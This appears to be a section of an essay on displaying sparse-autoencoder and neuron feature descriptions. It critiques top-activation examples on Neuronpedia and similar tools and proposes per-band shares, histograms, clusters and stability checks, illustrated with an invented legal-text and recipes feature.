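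The page lists an activation density of 0.216%. If that is the share of tokens on which the unit is active, the unit is active on about 10,000 of the corpus's 4.7 million tokens, and a list of 20 top examples would cover 0.2% of those. The figures vary widely between pages. For a unit in Gemma 3 27B described as "mathematical intervals and ranges", Neuronpedia used 122 million tokens of chatbot conversations, and the density of 0.005% means about 6,000 active tokens. Another unit on Neuronpedia, whose entire description is a comma, was active on only about 60 of two million tokens, so a reader could look at every active token.

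Neuronpedia advertises top activations, top output tokens, activation density and live testing on a visitor's own text. None of these shows what share of the tokens that activate a feature fit its description.

The descriptions also rely on the top of the distribution. In Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method, which produced "mathematical intervals and ranges", the explainer receives 24 tokens around each maximum activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. On one Neuronpedia page, the explainer's working notes appear in place of the description. They show that it received the strongest tokens, the tokens right after them, the promoted output tokens and the strongest texts. The strongest token was always "fact", in words such as "fact-checking" and "factories". The notes alternate between two explanations, the idea of factual information and the letters "fact",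 and the explainer had no weaker activations to help distinguish them.

In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) says the site switched to shorter descriptions because they are quicker to read and take up less space in a crowded interface. The older method had described one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new method labeled it "cities" because the output tokens the feature promoted were all cities. This label may better describe the feature's effect on the output, but readers can no longer learn from it which texts activate the feature. Lin acknowledges that the new method may miss subtler patterns in longer texts, though he hadn't found an example.

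Neuronpedia also has a score that covers the whole distribution, called *eleuther_fuzz*. It applies fuzzing to the same mix of test contexts that Paulo and colleagues used, then averages the success rates on activating and non-activating contexts into one number. Printing the success rate for each quantile would show where the description fails and would take no extra computation.

### Examples from every activation level

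Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each, so their feature pages show examples from several activation levels. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, Neuronpedia's pages derive from Anthropic's through an open-source reproduction called SAE Vis.

Examples from equal intervals show what weaker activations look like, but not how common they are. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes Anthropic's 2024 pages for this, using the Claude 3 Sonnet feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge. By a rough reading of Anthropic's graph, the name fits only very high activations, which are less than 10% of the total, and a typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The post recommends that Anthropic put each interval's share of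 the activations in that interval's heading. *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* likewise concludes that only a small fraction of activations are strong enough for the labels to be trusted.

One reply to the first post argues that large activations matter more to the model, so it would be better to report each concept's share of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues had plotted their Arabic feature this way and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text. Both figures are useful, since one measures how often a concept activates the feature and the other measures how much activation it contributes.

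The same researchers also showed examples where a feature disagreed with its description. They compared a feature for DNA sequences with an automatic test for strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and showed random examples at four activation levels, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements, the feature was right to activate on DNA that the test had missed, for instance because "TGG AGT" contains a space. A percentage alone would have made the feature look less specific than it was. A display should include some of the mismatched examples as well as their number.

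### Area charts

An area chart shows how a feature's meaning changes with its activation. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) made three for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They divided each neuron's activation range, from most negative to highest, into equal intervals and collected a fixed number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. The horizontal axis shows activation, and the height of each coloured area is a category's share of the images at that level.

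One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. More than 90% of the images that activate it above 30 standard deviations show or allude to Trump. A neuron associated with East Africa responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to be mostly about people's ethnicity. Someone auditing the model for bias could easily miss the response to ethnicity by looking only at the top images. Oikarinen and Weng used the same kind of chart for their snow-and-dogs neuron.

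The charts take a lot of work to make. The three charts required over 1,500 hand-labelled images and a search through millions of images to fill the most extreme intervals. Even then, one category for the Trump neuron contained only four images, so the researchers looked up 20 more to confirm that such images lower the neuron's activation.

Area charts also can't show where a feature fails to respond. In the invented corpus, for example, the feature is inactive on 3,000 legal texts, but these make up only 0.3% of the contexts with zero activation. Ten random examples from those contexts would have only a 3% chance of including a legal text. Goh and colleagues call this limitation precision without recall, but they treat the neuron as the detector, so in the terms used here it is recall without precision.

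To avoid this, Goh and colleagues started from the category. They searched for photographs of 11 public figures giving a speech at a microphone and plotted how strongly each person's photographs activated the Trump neuron. This method can reveal missing responses, although an image search may not return typical pictures.

### Why each band needs its share

The table divides the activations of the invented feature for legal text and recipes into five equal bands.

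| Activation | Share of activating contexts | Share of total activation | Legal text within the band | Recipes within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30% | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| 2–4 | 30% | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| 4–6 | 32% | 47% | 6% | 94% |
| 6–8 | 4% | 8% | 100% | 0% |
| 8–10 | 4% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

In an area chart with equal space for each band, legal text would fill 41% of the area, about four times its true share. Knowing each band's share makes it possible to correct this impression. Let $s_b$ be band $b$'s share of the activating contexts, and suppose that $k_b$ of the $n_b$ examples from the band show the concept. The concept's overall share is then approximately

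$$\hat p = \sum_b s_b\,\frac{k_b}{n_b}.$$

Suppose one of the ten examples from the 4–6 band is a legal text, as are all 20 from the two highest bands. The raw count is 21 out of 50, or 42%. The corrected estimate is $0.32 \times 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.04$, or about 11%.

Making each band's width proportional to its share would also correct the impression, but the two highest bands would shrink to 8% of the chart. Bands of equal width, each labeled with its share, keep the strong activations readable.

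### Building the full display

A full display starts with the name of the corpus and the number of contexts in it. The best reason to name the corpus is that the top sentences for some BERT neurons changed from one corpus to another. If several corpora are available, the display should show separate examples for each. Nobody has tested whether readers pay attention to the name of a corpus.

The share of contexts with zero activation comes next, because a description's precision on ordinary text depends heavily on it. This share is 99% for the invented feature. If a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, the display needs a stated cutoff instead, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

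A histogram takes almost no effort to make, since a program can count every activation. SAEfarer included one, but the study didn't test whether it changed the participants' conclusions.

Randomly chosen examples from each band appear below the histogram, with the band's share in the heading. The evidence for including them is that a feature's meaning changes with its activation in some trained networks. People also predicted activations better with nine high-activation and nine low-activation images than with a single one, but all of those images came from the extremes, and it is unknown whether examples from the middle help people.

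Clusters can summarise a feature's examples when there are too many to read. The display should include a description of each cluster, its share of the activating contexts and its share of the total activation. DUNE's comparison with random splits is good evidence that clustering can separate real differences, but the number of clusters depends partly on the settings. The display should therefore also include the clustering method and indicate whether one description would fit two clusters equally well.

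Readers also need examples that fit a description but don't activate the feature. SAE units with high description scores sometimes fail to activate on new texts that fit the description. Random sampling finds too few of these texts, so a researcher has to search for them by keyword or with a language model. The search will favour obvious cases, so the percentage of texts found that fail to activate the feature is only an approximate measure. If a feature is described as "legal text" but most of the legal texts that don't activate it are news reports about trials, "contracts and court documents" might be a better description.

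The display should show the contexts that no description fits separately, because they are the most direct evidence that the descriptions are incomplete. The clustering studies described earlier didn't report how many of these contexts there were. If there are only a few, the display can show them all.

Finally, the display should state how common a concept could be and still have been missed. Rearranging the earlier sample-size formula gives the 95% limit for a concept that is absent from $n$ random activating contexts:

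$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The limit is 1.0% for 300 contexts and 5.8% for 50 random examples. It rises to 8.8% if the 50 examples are ten from each of the five bands, because the three lowest bands contain 92% of the contexts but supply only 30 of the examples.

Few interpretability tools print this kind of uncertainty. One exception is a Goodfire viewer that shows whether groups of features are more active on preferred or rejected chatbot answers. It uses 95% confidence intervals to avoid strong conclusions from small samples. It is unclear how well readers would understand a limit on something nobody has observed.

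This is the finished display for the invented feature. An asterisk marks numbers invented here for the first time or calculated from them. The ranges are 95% intervals and don't account for the scorer's mistakes.

| Item | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Corpus | 1,000,000 contexts |
| Sample | 300* random activating contexts, sorted by a scorer |
| Zero activation | 99% of contexts |
| Histogram | 0–2: 30%; 2–4: 30%; 4–6: 32%; 6–8: 4%; 8–10: 4% |
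| Examples | Five* random contexts from each band |
| Cluster: recipes | 266 of 300* (89%, range 85–92%); 78%* of total activation |
| Cluster: legal text | 27 of 300* (9%, range 6–13%); 20%* of total activation |
| Recipes that leave the feature off | 46 of 200* found by search (23%, range 18–29%); five* shown |
| Legal texts that leave the feature off | 152 of 200* found by search (76%, range 70–81%); five* shown |
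| Contexts that fit neither description | 7 of 300* (2%, range 1–5%); all shown |
| Largest share a missed concept could have | 1%*, or about 4%* if the seven unexplained contexts share a concept |

The last row depends on a judgment about the seven unexplained contexts. If they are fragments of recipes and contracts, such as a list of quantities with no dish named, the 1% limit holds. If they have something else in common, the feature has a third meaning, which could account for about 4% of its activating contexts.

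### A checklist and a stability check

A display for one feature still doesn't show how much its description and scores depend on the procedure. The researchers behind *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, who found that scores change greatly from draw to draw, propose that every study report five things:

- **Corpus:** its name, size and type of content
- **Sampling:** the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, such as ten from the top 100
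- **Draws:** the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- **Explainer:** the model's name and version
- **Stability:** at least one of the two measures described below

The checklist should include the explainer, because changing it can greatly change the description. With Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, Gemini 2.0 Flash described one Gemma feature as "con", while GPT-4.1 nano described it as "science/tech". The checklist should also include the scorer, the test contexts and the cutoff for counting a feature as active, since changing any of these can change the score.

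For the stability check, researchers repeat the whole evaluation while varying one part of it. The paper recommends varying the draw, which is cheap to repeat and often causes the most instability. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5. The lists of the $k$ highest-scoring features should also overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. For two lists $A$ and $B$, the overlap is the Jaccard index,

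$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The researchers call a pass on both measures a minimum condition for comparing studies, not a guarantee that the scores are valid.

The overlap threshold is lenient for short lists. With 239 features and lists of ten, one shared feature gives $J = 1/19$, which is more than twice the chance level. Two random lists share at least one feature about 35% of the time. Five draws give ten pairs of lists, and averaging over those pairs lowers the chance of a false pass to a few percent. Researchers could also set a higher threshold or use longer lists.

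Neither measure works for a single feature, because both compare features with each other. A display could instead show the descriptions from five draws side by side, with the range of their scores on the same large set of test contexts. If all five descriptions mention recipes and legal text, the reader has good reason to think the result doesn't depend on a lucky sample.

### A short form for browsing and a full form for conclusions

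The full display contains 42 passages: 25 from the bands, ten on which the feature is inactive, and seven that fit neither description. At 32 tokens each, they take four or five minutes to read. Reading the displays for 100,000 features would take about four years of full-time work. Hand-grading is slow too. Bricken and colleagues graded only 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons.

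A wide sample can also make the description worse, as happened with the feature for leftovers. But top examples don't reliably prevent vague descriptions. Among 20 recent descriptions from Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a variant of OpenAI's method, five were phrases like "unclear" or "seemingly random text and code snippets", possibly because the features themselves are hard to describe. A sensible compromise is to write a description from strong examples, or from one cluster at a time, and then test it on the whole distribution.

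The evidence supports using two forms, although this is a recommendation and nobody has tested either on readers. The short form, for browsing thousands of features, would have:

- a description based on top examples, with its recall on about 50 random activating contexts
- the corpus, the share of contexts that activate the feature, and a small histogram
- one top example and one from the middle of the ranking

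For the invented feature, the first line would be something like "legal text (fits 10% of activating contexts)". The middle example would be a recipe with an activation of about 3.3. Either one should be enough for a reader to see that the label is incomplete. Low recall could also trigger a second description, written from a random sample.

The full form is for any feature used to support a conclusion, such as a published claim about a model or an alarm in a safety monitor. It would include everything in the finished display, the five fields of the checklist, and the descriptions from repeated draws. If the conclusion is about what the model uses the feature for, the form also needs the results of switching the feature off at different activation levels.

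When someone investigates a particular activation, the page should open at the band that contains it. A bank auditor who looks up an alarm with an activation of 4.5 would then see that more than nine in ten contexts in that band are recipes before seeing any of the legal texts among the top examples.
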